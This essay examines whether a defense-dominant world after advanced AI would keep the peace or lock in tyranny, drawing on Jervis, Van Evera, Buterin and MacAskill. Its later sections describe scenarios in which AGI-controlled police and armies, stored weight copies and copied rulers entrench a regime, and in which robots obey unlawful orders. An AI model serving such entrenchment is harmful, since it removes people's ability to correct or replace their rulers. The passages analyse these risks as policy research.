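# The costs of a defense-dominant world for the transition to advanced AI

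## What it means for defense to have the advantage

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender must spend to prevent it. A situation is defense-dominant when holding territory, resources or power costs much less than taking them. Since the 1970s, some political scientists have argued that war is rarer under these conditions. Many people who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now hope for a defense-dominant world because it might keep the peace among independent powers without a world government. For example, the programmer Vitalik Buterin has proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which would speed up technologies that favor defense and spread power. But defense dominance may also lead to long stalemates, rulers whom nobody can remove, values that become fixed within secure borders, and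 global dangers that nobody can stop at their source.

### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, as a result, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe, so they arm in turn. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states can rarely protect themselves so harmlessly. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also strangle Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis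 agreed that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but he thought the British often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

If the trap is so general, Jervis asked, "why are we not all dead?" Much of his answer depends on two variables. The first is whether defense or offense has the advantage, meaning whether a state can protect and hold its own land more easily than it can destroy another's army and take its land. The second is whether anyone can tell defensive arms and policies from offensive ones. Forts and fixed guns cannot cross a border, so a state that buys little else shows its neighbors that it doesn't plan to invade, while a state that starts buying heavy mobile artillery gives them some warning that it might. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

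| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains but is weaker, and states can often be safe at the same time |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

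Jervis placed most periods of history in the top right-hand box. He argued that Europe could have been in the bottom right-hand box before 1914, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. But Europe's leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, and each side saw reasons to move first. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, went further and concluded that beliefs about the balance affect the risk of war more than the actual balance does.

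The second variable is harder to apply, because weapons that seem defensive can support an attack. Anti-aircraft missiles must wait for the enemy to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover its troops. Forts can also help an aggressor by freeing its army to fight on another frontier. Jervis cites Churchill's report that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because France would no longer be able to come to their aid by marching into Germany.

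### The balance as a ratio of costs

In 1998, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined advantage as a ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs in order to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attack costs three times as much as stopping it, the ratio is 3:1 and the defense has the advantage. A country that spends $10 billion on its defense can then hold off a neighbor that spends less than $30 billion on attacking it, but not one that can afford to spend $40 billion. The ratio measures how hard conquest is, but whether a particular country can manage it also depends on that country's wealth.

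An example from Van Evera shows why the size of the ratio matters. One state has twice the forces of its rival, and then an upheaval reverses their positions. If an attacker needs a three-to-one superiority, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change. If an attacker needs only one and a half to one, whichever state is stronger can conquer the other, so the state about to fall behind has a strong reason to attack while it still can.

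Jervis had framed the same idea as a question of whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer largely determines whether an arms race dies down. If attacking costs three times as much as defending and one state adds $90 million of arms, its rival can restore its own safety with $30 million. If the first state treats all of that as a new threat, it needs $10 million to answer, the rival then needs a little over $3 million, and the race fades out after the two have spent $135 million in total. If stopping an attack instead costs three times as much as mounting one, the rival must answer the $90 million with $270 million, the first state must reply with $810 million, and the race ends only when one of them runs out of money or starts a war.

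Jervis distinguished the cost of offsetting the other side's arms from whether a state with a given stock of weapons does better to strike first or to wait. The two usually go together, but the first mainly affects arms races, while the second affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

The ratio is hard to measure. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, imagined measuring it for conventional weapons through a yearly contest at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on troops and any weapons on the market, at current prices, and would have to hold a set position. The attacking commander would get larger and larger sums until the attackers won, say, 90 percent of the time. The sum at which that happened would be the balance for the year. Lynn-Jones suggested a computer simulation as an alternative.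 Even a perfect result would only isolate the effect of technology, while skill, geography and politics also vary in real wars. Some scholars also doubt that a whole era has a single balance.

Van Evera and Lynn-Jones also caution against calling every defensive advantage "dominance." Conquering is almost never easier than defending, as Van Evera observes, so defenders normally have some advantage. He uses "defense dominant" to mean that conquest is very difficult, and Lynn-Jones would reserve the term for a very large advantage. On that usage, a ratio of 3:1 is probably an ordinary advantage. The hopes and fears about a defense-dominant world concern a much larger one.

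### Conquest, harm and deterrence

All these definitions are about taking and holding territory. People often use "defense" to mean other things, which causes a good deal of confusion. A country may be able to stop conquest, meaning that no one can occupy its land and keep it. It may be able to survive harm, meaning that its people and institutions come through an attack. Or it may be able to deter attacks by threatening punishment, whether or not it could stop one. A country can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an army that can repel any invader offers no protection against an epidemic, and a population with deep shelters and full granaries might survive a bombardment but still lose the war that follows.

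Jervis argued in 1978 that nuclear weapons had the same effect on the security dilemma as defense having the advantage, even though he reported general agreement that defense against nuclear attack was impossible. A state could destroy its rival's cities, but it could not first destroy all of the rival's missiles, since many were in submarines it could not find. The surviving missiles would destroy its own cities in reply, and that damage would far outweigh the value of any land it seized. Jervis called this a triumph of deterrence. Deterrence was also cheap, with the United States then spending less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

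It cost less to attack a city with missiles than to shield it, so people were in danger. But a state could preserve its ability to retaliate for much less than its rival spent trying to destroy that ability, so territory was safe.

This produces what Jervis called a "reversal of common sense". A state that could shield its own cities would no longer fear retaliation, so it could threaten others and change the status quo by force. Under deterrence, a shield over a city therefore counts as an offensive weapon. Some arms controllers of the time opposed anti-missile systems around cities but favored them around missile fields, where they protected the ability to retaliate. Anyone who proposes favoring all defensive technology has to account for such cases.

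For Lynn-Jones, the nuclear revolution is probably the closest thing to real defense dominance, and he quotes Glaser's view that the superpowers' arsenals clearly established it. He also notes that the political scientist Richard Betts rejects the argument that nuclear weapons are defensive. The disagreement is partly about what "defense" means. Nuclear states can defend their territory well but can do little to shield their people from attack, so their people's safety depends on each government believing that the other would carry out its threat. Such threats are most believable when a state is protecting what it already has. As Jervis pointed out, a threat to destroy cities is hardly credible as a way to make a rival give up a position it has long held.

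### Whose defense, and against whom

The cost of attack relative to defense can change depending on who is attacking and who is defending. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, defines defense-dominance as a situation in which defending "territory, resources, or positions of power" is much easier and cheaper than attacking or conquering them. Positions of power belong in this definition because a president can lose office to a rival general, a crowd or an electorate as well as to a foreign army. A country may be nearly impossible to invade while its citizens have no protection from their own police.

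A defensive advantage may protect a people or only its ruler. In medieval Europe, a castle let a baron hold out against a king with a far larger army, until cannon made castles easier to breach. Jervis remarks that states consolidate their power internally in periods when conquest is easy, "for instance, by destroying the feudal barons." The king was building a state, but to the barons this was conquest. Whether the people who worked a baron's land gained or lost depended on whether the king or the baron treated them better, not on the strength of the castle.

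In Lynn-Jones's summary of Van Evera's theory, popular governments have been harder to conquer since about 1800 because they can organize guerrilla resistance, while unpopular ones are open to subversion. This gives a ruler some reason to keep the population on his side, at least as long as he needs people to fight for him. Entrenchment means making one's own removal from power unlikely. Safety from foreign armies protects a ruler from removal by conquest, but not by revolt, coup or election, unless he can use the same technology against those too.

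### The transition to advanced AI, and lock-in

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI goes from being a tool to being able to do most human intellectual work better than people. This transition could settle the balance between offense and defense, which has always shifted in the past. Castles and trenches each favored defenders until attackers found an answer, such as cannon against castles. Forethought expects AI to speed up technological change so much that the world might go through many decisive inventions within years or decades. If most possible inventions exist by then, new ones will no longer upset the balance, and an advantage for defense at that point might last.

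People who worry about this call the result lock-in. Forethought uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The world can still change after lock-in. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, its form of government might keep changing for centuries, even though the moment it prevailed could have settled a great deal. The definition covers both good and bad outcomes, and it is imprecise because no one can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

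Lock-in can also happen where attack is easy. One power may conquer all the others and then arrange things to suit itself, which Forethought also lists as a route to lock-in. Defense-dominance is a different route, in which no power can conquer the others, so each keeps what it has. The starting shares then matter a great deal, because nobody can redistribute them by force.

Jervis wrote in 1978 that if the defense became strong enough, states would have no security problems left, and the loss of force as a means of change would probably "tend to freeze the distribution of values". He seems to have meant the things that states value, such as land and influence, more than moral beliefs, and he expected peaceful means of change to have more scope in such a world. Forethought similarly writes that the replacement of one regime by another through conquest, an old source of change in history,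 "could dry up". The essay leaves open whether that would be good or bad overall. Conquest has mostly been a catastrophe for the conquered, but it has also brought down barons and tyrants whom their own subjects could not overthrow.

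## The case that a defense-dominant world is safer

Van Evera gives the most detailed version of the standard argument. He holds that war is "far more likely when conquest is easy" and describes ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. People who hope for a defense-dominant transition to advanced AI usually add that free societies do better where defense is easy, and that a world of many secure states is the best protection against a single global tyranny.

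### From easy conquest to war

Some of the ten effects work through greed. Van Evera argues that when conquest is easy, even fairly moderate governments are tempted to attack, and they have less reason to fear revenge because they win more completely. Other effects work through fear. A country whose border is hard to defend wants the hills on the other side, a buffer zone, or a secure supply of raw materials. It also worries more about who governs its neighbors, because a hostile neighbor can do it more harm.

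The underlying problem is that taking one province can make it easier to take the next, so a small loss may prove fatal and a small gain may let a state dominate a whole region. States then fight over things that would not otherwise be worth a war, and each expects its neighbors to do the same.

Easy conquest also encourages states to act quickly. It gives a declining state a reason to fight early and makes a successful surprise attack more valuable. It also makes leaders quicker to attempt a fait accompli, in which they seize what they want and dare others to respond. Leaders who do this cannot easily back down without humiliation, and because few people can know of the plan beforehand, few can point out its mistakes.

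Negotiation is also harder when a small advantage can decide a war. Governments gain more by cheating on agreements, so they demand stricter checks on one another, yet they keep more secrets, which makes checking harder. They can therefore agree only on the few subjects where they can be nearly certain of catching a cheat, and their other disputes go unsettled. Secrecy also drives arms races. A government that cannot see its rival's forces will prepare for the worst because, as Van Evera puts it, "underspending is disastrous whereas overspending is merely wasteful."

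Finally, easy conquest tends to make conquest easier still. States buy more offensive forces because those forces work. They also stand by reckless allies they cannot do without, so those allies take more risks. When the defense is strong, these effects reverse. States buy fewer weapons, and fewer of those weapons are offensive. At least one formal model of conflict supports this view in the extreme case where the defense is very strong.

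The political scientist James Fearon objects that easy conquest should make leaders more cautious about starting a war, because they could be totally defeated. Van Evera accepts the logic but says very few leaders in history have reasoned this way. He also concedes that strong defenses have two drawbacks. States that feel safe do less to rescue others, so an aggressor can take its victims one at a time. And a peaceful country may need offensive forces to help an ally, as France did in 1938 and 1939, when Germany threatened Czechoslovakia and Poland. Van Evera thinks the dangers of easy conquest outweigh both drawbacks.

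### What the historical record shows

Van Evera tested the theory on Europe since 1789, China from 722 to 221 BCE, and the United States since 1789. He chose them partly because the offense-defense balance, or people's beliefs about it, changed sharply within each. For Europe, he estimated how easy conquest was in each period from military technology and doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments, and diplomacy (whether allies and outside powers would help a victim). He then estimated how easy leaders believed conquest was, and compared both estimates with the amount of war among the great powers.

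| Period | Side that conditions favored | Side that leaders thought they favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1815–1856 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
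| 1919–1945 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Beliefs about the offense-defense balance were the opposite of reality only in the period that includes the First World War, and the amount of war in that period fits the beliefs. The pattern across countries also fits the theory. Prussia, later Germany, had the least defensible borders and the most tempting opportunities to attack, and it started the most major wars. Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, which were protected by mountains or water, fought very little.

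Van Evera considers this a fairly strong test, because no obvious rival theory explains why war in Europe rose and fell when it did. But the test covers only eight periods, and the ratings are his own estimates, which he made knowing when the wars had happened. Diplomacy also accounted for much of the change in how easy conquest was. Between 1856 and 1871, changes in weapons helped both attackers and defenders. Conquest became easy mainly because Britain withdrew from continental affairs and Russia stopped caring about the balance among the western powers, which left Prussia free to fight Denmark, Austria and France in turn. It became hard again when Britain returned and Bismarck built a network of defensive alliances. Better defensive technology would therefore supply only part of what kept the peace in Europe.

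The 1930s complicate the lesson about beliefs. Hitler thought attack was even easier than it was, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated how easy it was. Their confidence in defense kept them from rushing into war, but it also made German expansion look less alarming, so they did less to stop it.

In China the change was slower and much larger. Before about 550 BCE, defenders often won, including in all three great battles between the rival states of Tsin and Ch'i. A code of conduct confined war to certain seasons and forbade killing the enemy's wounded. Then mass infantry replaced chariots, armies grew large enough to march past border forts, and siege engines improved. Casualties rose into the hundreds of thousands, and armies massacred their prisoners. The number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth and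 one in the late third, after Ch'in conquered the rest in nine years. Van Evera calls this test weak because historians know too little about ancient Chinese politics to rule out other causes.

The American case is only a little stronger. With oceans on two sides and no great power nearby, the United States fought other great powers three times in two hundred years, compared with an average of five for Britain, France, Russia and Germany. Democracy or the lack of a shared border to quarrel over might explain the difference just as well as safety does. Safety also did not stop the United States from expanding across the continent or taking colonies from Spain, so a secure state may still attack weak neighbors.

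Van Evera finds that great powers have been surprisingly safe. None has permanently lost its sovereignty since 1789. Unprovoked attackers overran a great power only twice, France both times, and others helped it recover. Provoked attackers did so six times, usually after the victim had lashed out at threats it had exaggerated or imagined. If he is right, governments could have had much of the benefit of a defense-dominant world by recognizing how secure they were.

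### Buterin's political argument

Buterin (2023), who created the Ethereum blockchain, is less concerned with great powers than with how people govern themselves. In *My techno-optimism*, he grants that strong defenses save lives and wealth, but he thinks people overlook that they also help open and free forms of government survive. His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power and referendums settle major questions. He says that good political strategy and the mountains both helped the country survive. He makes the same point about Zomia, a highland region of Asia whose peoples, in the anthropologist James C. Scott's account, long lived outside the reach of states. The open Eurasian steppe is his example of the opposite. His ideal is a place, like Switzerland or an island, that outsiders can easily trade with but can hardly invade.

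These are illustrations more than evidence, since Buterin picked places that fit. But he does offer a mechanism, which is that good defenses leave a society with fewer decisions about whom to go after, and communities are bad at making those decisions together. If computers are easy to break into, governments must go after each hacker, often by invading people's privacy, and if vaccines come slowly, they must go after people who spread disease. Buterin saw the problem on a small scale at Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which many small donations steer a common fund for public projects. When it let people pay to take money away from a project, many of them hated it. He concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on what to punish than on what to support, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board.

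Buterin sorts defensive technology into four kinds:

- Physical defense on a large scale includes missile shields, but he thinks people underrate tougher infrastructure, such as satellite internet and supplies of food and power that can survive a broken supply chain. He even counts self-sufficient settlements on other planets.
- Biological defense includes air filtering, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local laboratories can make.
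- Cyber defense covers attacks where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a digital wallet.
- Information defense deals with cases where they cannot, such as misleading claims. He likes Community Notes, a system that attaches corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

A scenario in his sequel, *d/acc* (2025), shows how he expects this to work. In 2042 a new virus reaches a city where most buildings already filter their air. Pocket air testers get a software update to detect the virus. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough for each case to cause fewer than one new case on average. The outbreak ends in two months without a lockdown or other compulsory measures.

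Buterin and Van Evera mean different things by defense. Van Evera counts nuclear weapons as a gain for defenders, so the peace among great powers after 1945 is one of his best cases. Buterin classes these weapons as favoring offense and would not have wanted anyone to accelerate their development, so a peace that rested on them gives d/acc little direct support.

### Why not put someone in charge?

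The obvious alternative to a defense-dominant world is to give one trusted body enough power to keep everyone safe. Buterin complains of "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme and secretive power and hope the group uses it well. His example was OpenAI's five-person board, which tried to fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and would not explain why. He fears that AI will make concentrated power much harder to escape. Past tyrants could not watch everyone, and their soldiers sometimes refused to shoot. A regime that used software for surveillance and robots as soldiers would have neither weakness, and might last forever.

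In the sequel, Buterin argues that each part of his program is needed. Spreading powerful technology widely without favoring defense risks either a catastrophe or the rise of a "protector" who never gives up power. Pursuing defense through central control is also risky, because the center may itself be the danger. He points to the possibility that government-funded research caused the Covid pandemic, and to the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus spreads through the air. And anyone who wants to halt technology altogether has to deal with those who cheat. Buterin wants defense like Switzerland's, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism", so he accepts that some kinds of defense mostly help rulers.

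Other writers have made a more general case for keeping many states. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, that free neighbors helped undermine the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. People living under those regimes, including some leaders, could see that people elsewhere lived better. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbors, so Caplan saw political unification as a serious risk. Robin Hanson, also an economist, worries about decay as well as tyranny. Organizations tend to decay with age, and rivals normally replace them. A world government would have no rivals, so its decline or a single disastrous decision could ruin everyone.

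Suppose any government has a 10 percent chance of turning into a lasting tyranny. With a single world government, there is a 10 percent chance that all of humanity ends up under tyranny. With ten states that each run the same risk independently, the chance that all ten become tyrannies is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does rises to about 65 percent, and the expected share of states under tyranny is still 10 percent. Free states cannot invade a tyranny in a defense-dominant world, so whether its people can get out depends on how much the free states can do through example, trade and offering refuge. The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent. If the same surveillance technology tempts every government at once, ten states may be little safer than one.

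Strong defenses matter to this argument because they keep the number of states from shrinking. Ancient China went from two hundred states to one, and Van Evera argues that the growing power of attackers made that possible.

### The idea reaches the AI companies

Defensive acceleration spread beyond Buterin's readers fairly quickly. The careers organization 80,000 Hours interviewed him on its podcast and pointed listeners to a startup program called "def/acc". By 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies were discussing the balance between attack and defense, mostly in biology.

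Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should fear from it. His answers include terrorists using these geniuses to cause destruction and a dictator or a company using them to seize power. He also writes of "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" (quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). A disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, vaccinate people and treat them. He doubts that an attack would come as soon as the means become widely available, but he sees a serious risk, over a few years, of one that could kill millions (passages reprinted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

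That is an argument for building defenses, but it also casts doubt on whether biology can become defense-dominant soon. Amodei's proposals rely heavily on the state. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks that AI models already pose. He wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to have the power to block those that fail. He also warns that a government could use an army of drones to entrench itself, because drones might follow unlawful orders that trained soldiers would resist.

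OpenAI describes one of its own programs as "defensive acceleration" (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The program sponsors developers of defensive tools to use GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine that OpenAI introduced in April 2026 (*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, 2026). One early partner, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA so that laboratories can refuse dangerous ones. OpenAI also gave access to selected US government and allied partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which aims to develop vaccines against new epidemic threats within 100 days.

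This covers only half of what Buterin proposed. He wants defensive tools that anyone can use and inspect, and that don't give more power to central authorities. OpenAI controls the model and decides who counts as a defender, and it has close ties to one government. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that the company had briefed the White House on the program and already had a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department. Vetting is reasonable, since a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen. But because of it, defense may come with more central control in biology, where companies have taken up the idea most eagerly.

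Buterin, the best-known advocate of decentralized defense, has moved some way in this direction too. The critique he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers who told him that superintelligence might be only a few years off, too soon for defenses to be ready. He responded that he would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week, with no way to exempt particular users. He calls both measures stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

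### What the case depends on

The case for a defense-dominant transition needs all of the following to be true, or nearly true:

- Governments recognize that conquest is hard. Europe's leaders in 1914 did not.
- Defense is strong enough to discourage war, and does not merely make wars longer.
- Invasion is the main thing to fear from other countries, or else each country can protect itself from the rest. A border that stops an army may not stop a virus or a hostile AI system.
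- The technology that keeps foreign armies out does not also keep a bad government in.
- Developers can tell which inventions will favor defense, and progress in one field, such as computer security, makes up for weakness in another, such as biology.
- The surviving states differ enough that they do not all make the same mistake.
- Defenses are ready before the most dangerous AI systems are, or someone can slow those systems down in the meantime.

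## The case that it locks in bad rulers and bad values

Strong defenses against foreign armies may also help a bad government stay in power. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) gives the most careful version of this worry in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that includes Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He asks whether anything people do now could still matter in the very distant future, and his answer depends partly on whether conquest remains possible.

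### What has kept history moving

MacAskill argues that civilization may stop changing. Skeptics say it has always been in flux, so the effects of present choices will fade, but a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it comes to rest in a slot. Rulers have had little control over the distant future because they die, cannot choose what the next generation will value, and leave behind institutions that do not reliably carry out their wishes. Mistakes, revolts, natural disasters, inventions and foreign armies also upset their plans. He thinks advanced technology could remove most of these causes of change.

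Defense-dominance would remove the threat from foreign armies. If it lasted until no new ways to attack were left to invent, whoever held territory and power at that point could keep them from outsiders indefinitely. MacAskill takes no side on whether this would be good or bad overall. He says it would not amount to lock-in by itself, because a society could still change through "the spread of ideas without shifts in power or ownership". He also cares more about whether a regime's values last than about whether the regime does. The pessimistic case therefore requires some way to stop change from within as well.

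### Why AI could do more than a castle

A baron in a strong castle still grew old, his garrison could open the gates to his enemies, and his heir might want different things. AI could solve all three problems for a modern ruler.

Suppose a government wants its constitution to last forever. Forethought describes a scheme, taken from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in which the government first trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The government then gives the AGI control of the police and the army, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and watch for anyone building disloyal robots. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the AGI behaves, in several places so that no single accident or attack can destroy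 them all.

In the last step, the government occasionally reloads the original copy of the AI to check the later versions, because an AI that keeps learning might gradually come to read the constitution differently. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

His main example is a power that dominates the world, but a single country could do the same at home. The arrangement could last indefinitely if the country kept its share of global power, which is easier if nobody can conquer it.

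All this requires developers to give an AI exactly the goal they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, also doubts that immortality keeps values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal, and software changes and decays even though it does not age. The stored copy partly overcomes this objection, because a frozen copy doesn't change. But it would have to apply old rules to situations that its makers never imagined, and they could not know in advance what it would decide.

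Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind or training an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and the regime could have lasted indefinitely, "absent external interference." A secure border would prevent military interference.

Researchers disagree about how much it would matter if rulers did not age. Bryan Caplan, the economist who wrote *The Totalitarian Threat*, told 80,000 Hours that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia today. The researcher Anders Sandberg built a statistical model from records of past political leaders and found that authoritarian leaders who did not age would stay in power only about four years longer on average. In a discussion of *Against immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism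 Forum, one participant found this only somewhat reassuring, because the danger comes from the few dictators who would last a very long time. Sandberg's estimate also reflects how often coups, wars and revolts removed leaders in the past, and a ruler with loyal robots and a secure border would be less vulnerable to all three.

Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The explanations he examines include longer lives and better methods of holding on to power.

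A ruler might also design his subjects to be loyal. MacAskill thinks that after AGI, a dictatorship's population would more likely support the government sincerely than secretly hate it, because the government would have made them that way. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose makers choose their preferences, and governments or parents might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. If a regime knew its subjects would never rebel, it would not need to watch them.

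Bad values could become locked in even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation with better views replaces them. If moral progress works the same way, a well-meaning democracy that passed on its exact values to its children would stop making moral progress. Adults might also make their own beliefs permanent, for example by making themselves unable to doubt their religion or their party, perhaps because their neighbors expected this as proof of loyalty.

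### How ten secure years become twenty

A ruler can start to entrench himself before any of these technologies exist. MacAskill describes leaders who can very probably stay in power for ten years and who use that time to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20. They use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine raised their life expectancy faster than they aged.

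Longer terms alone do not make a ruler permanent. Suppose his first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and he has a 90 percent chance of surviving each term. After ten terms, 10,230 years have passed, and the chance that he is still in power is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. That is high for such a long period, but it falls toward zero as the terms go on. To have a real chance of lasting forever, he must also make each term safer than the last. If his chance of losing power is 10 percent in the first term, 5 percent in the second, 2.5 percent in the third and so on, the chance that he never loses it is about 81 percent.

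MacAskill gives the general rule. If h(t) is the risk of losing power at time t, the chance of still holding power at time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its risk of ending, added up over all future time, is finite. For this, the risk must fall faster than 1/t, where t is time.

Defense-dominance matters because a ruler can do a lot to prevent coups and revolts but much less to prevent foreign conquest. Suppose that foreigners always have a 1 percent chance of conquering his country in any decade. However safe he is at home, his regime has at most a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000. If defense became so strong that the risk of conquest fell toward zero, conquest would no longer limit how long the regime could last.

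Governments would also have legitimate reasons to start widespread surveillance, since it might help to stop new dangers that rapid technological change could bring, such as biological weapons that many people can make. Once the surveillance exists, the people who run it can use it to stay in office. They may secure their own positions first and only later make particular laws permanent. People with good intentions have much the same motive to do this as people with bad ones, since a democrat may fear a future fascist government just as a fascist fears a democratic one.

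MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to lock in values. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived and gained power for about 250 years. If the United States led the world in advanced AI and built AI-enforced institutions on the same ideas, its founders would have shaped the very distant future. So lock-in can preserve good values as well as bad ones.

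### Mistreatment inside an enclave

A fortified enclave is a territory, institution or settlement that outsiders cannot enter or coerce without unacceptable losses. The worst case is one whose ruler is cruel to the people inside. MacAskill warns that people who become world dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that some might torture their enemies for fun. A dictator who was safe only within his own borders would be just as free to do so there. With AI workers and soldiers, he would also have less reason to keep anyone healthy or content.

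The victims might be digital minds. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) discusses a future in which people live alongside digital minds, some of which might be sentient or have other claims to moral or political status. Nobody has a reliable test for this. But if some digital minds can suffer, the number of victims would be limited by the available computers rather than by a country's population, because an owner could copy a mind many times. The copies could not escape, since whoever owned the hardware would decide whether they ran. Outsiders might be unable to tell the facility from an ordinary data center.

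It could be hard even to agree that something was wrong. If a ruler had designed his subjects to approve of how he treated them, they would tell visitors that they were happy and might fight anyone who came to free them.

### The duty to rescue

In *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, the philosopher Cécile Fabre assumes that there is a duty to protect the victims of mass atrocities. She argues that unarmed peacekeepers are unlikely to protect them alone in large conflicts such as Syria's, so the duty sometimes requires war. But a just war must be a last resort with a reasonable chance of success, do no disproportionate harm, and distinguish soldiers from civilians. Intervention against a strong enough enclave would almost never have a reasonable chance of success. Since no one has a duty to do what they cannot do, outsiders would have no duty to rescue the people inside.

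Fabre uses Chiara Cordelli's idea of "prospective duties" to argue that countries should keep armies. Someone who cannot swim has no duty to save a child drowning in a deep pond, but if she could have foreseen the emergency and could easily have learned to swim, she did wrong earlier by not learning. The same reasoning applies to people who help to bring about a defense-dominant world. If they can foresee atrocities that nobody will be able to stop, they cannot later excuse themselves by saying that rescue was impossible.

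However, people need not prepare for a rescue if doing so would burden them excessively, and they may not impose burdens on others that those others could not reasonably be expected to bear. Fabre is replying to the philosopher Ned Dobos, who objects that armies train soldiers out of their natural horror of killing, sometimes seize power, may provoke the attacks they are supposed to prevent, and fight unjust wars even under well-meaning leaders. She thinks that safeguards can reduce several of these dangers, and that the risk of a coup should weigh much more heavily in countries prone to coups.

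Keeping conquest easy everywhere would be a far greater burden than keeping one army, because it would expose every small, peaceful country to attack by its neighbors for the sake of rescues that might never happen. This is probably too much to ask by Fabre's own standard. Her argument is stronger where outsiders helped to build the enclave. She holds that a country that sells arms to a dictatorship with a record of atrocities must be ready to make greater sacrifices to protect the regime's victims later. The same reasoning would apply to a government or company that sold such a regime AI or defenses.

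Nuclear deterrence already leaves outsiders little hope of using force to save the victims of a nuclear-armed government. In a thoroughly defense-dominant world, weaker governments would have similar protection.

### Whether conquest improves anything

The end of conquest is a serious loss only if conquest did some good. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on part of *Better Futures*, see no reason why people with the right moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. One of MacAskill's examples supports this view. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 the sect, which better defenses might have saved, had disappeared from Europe.

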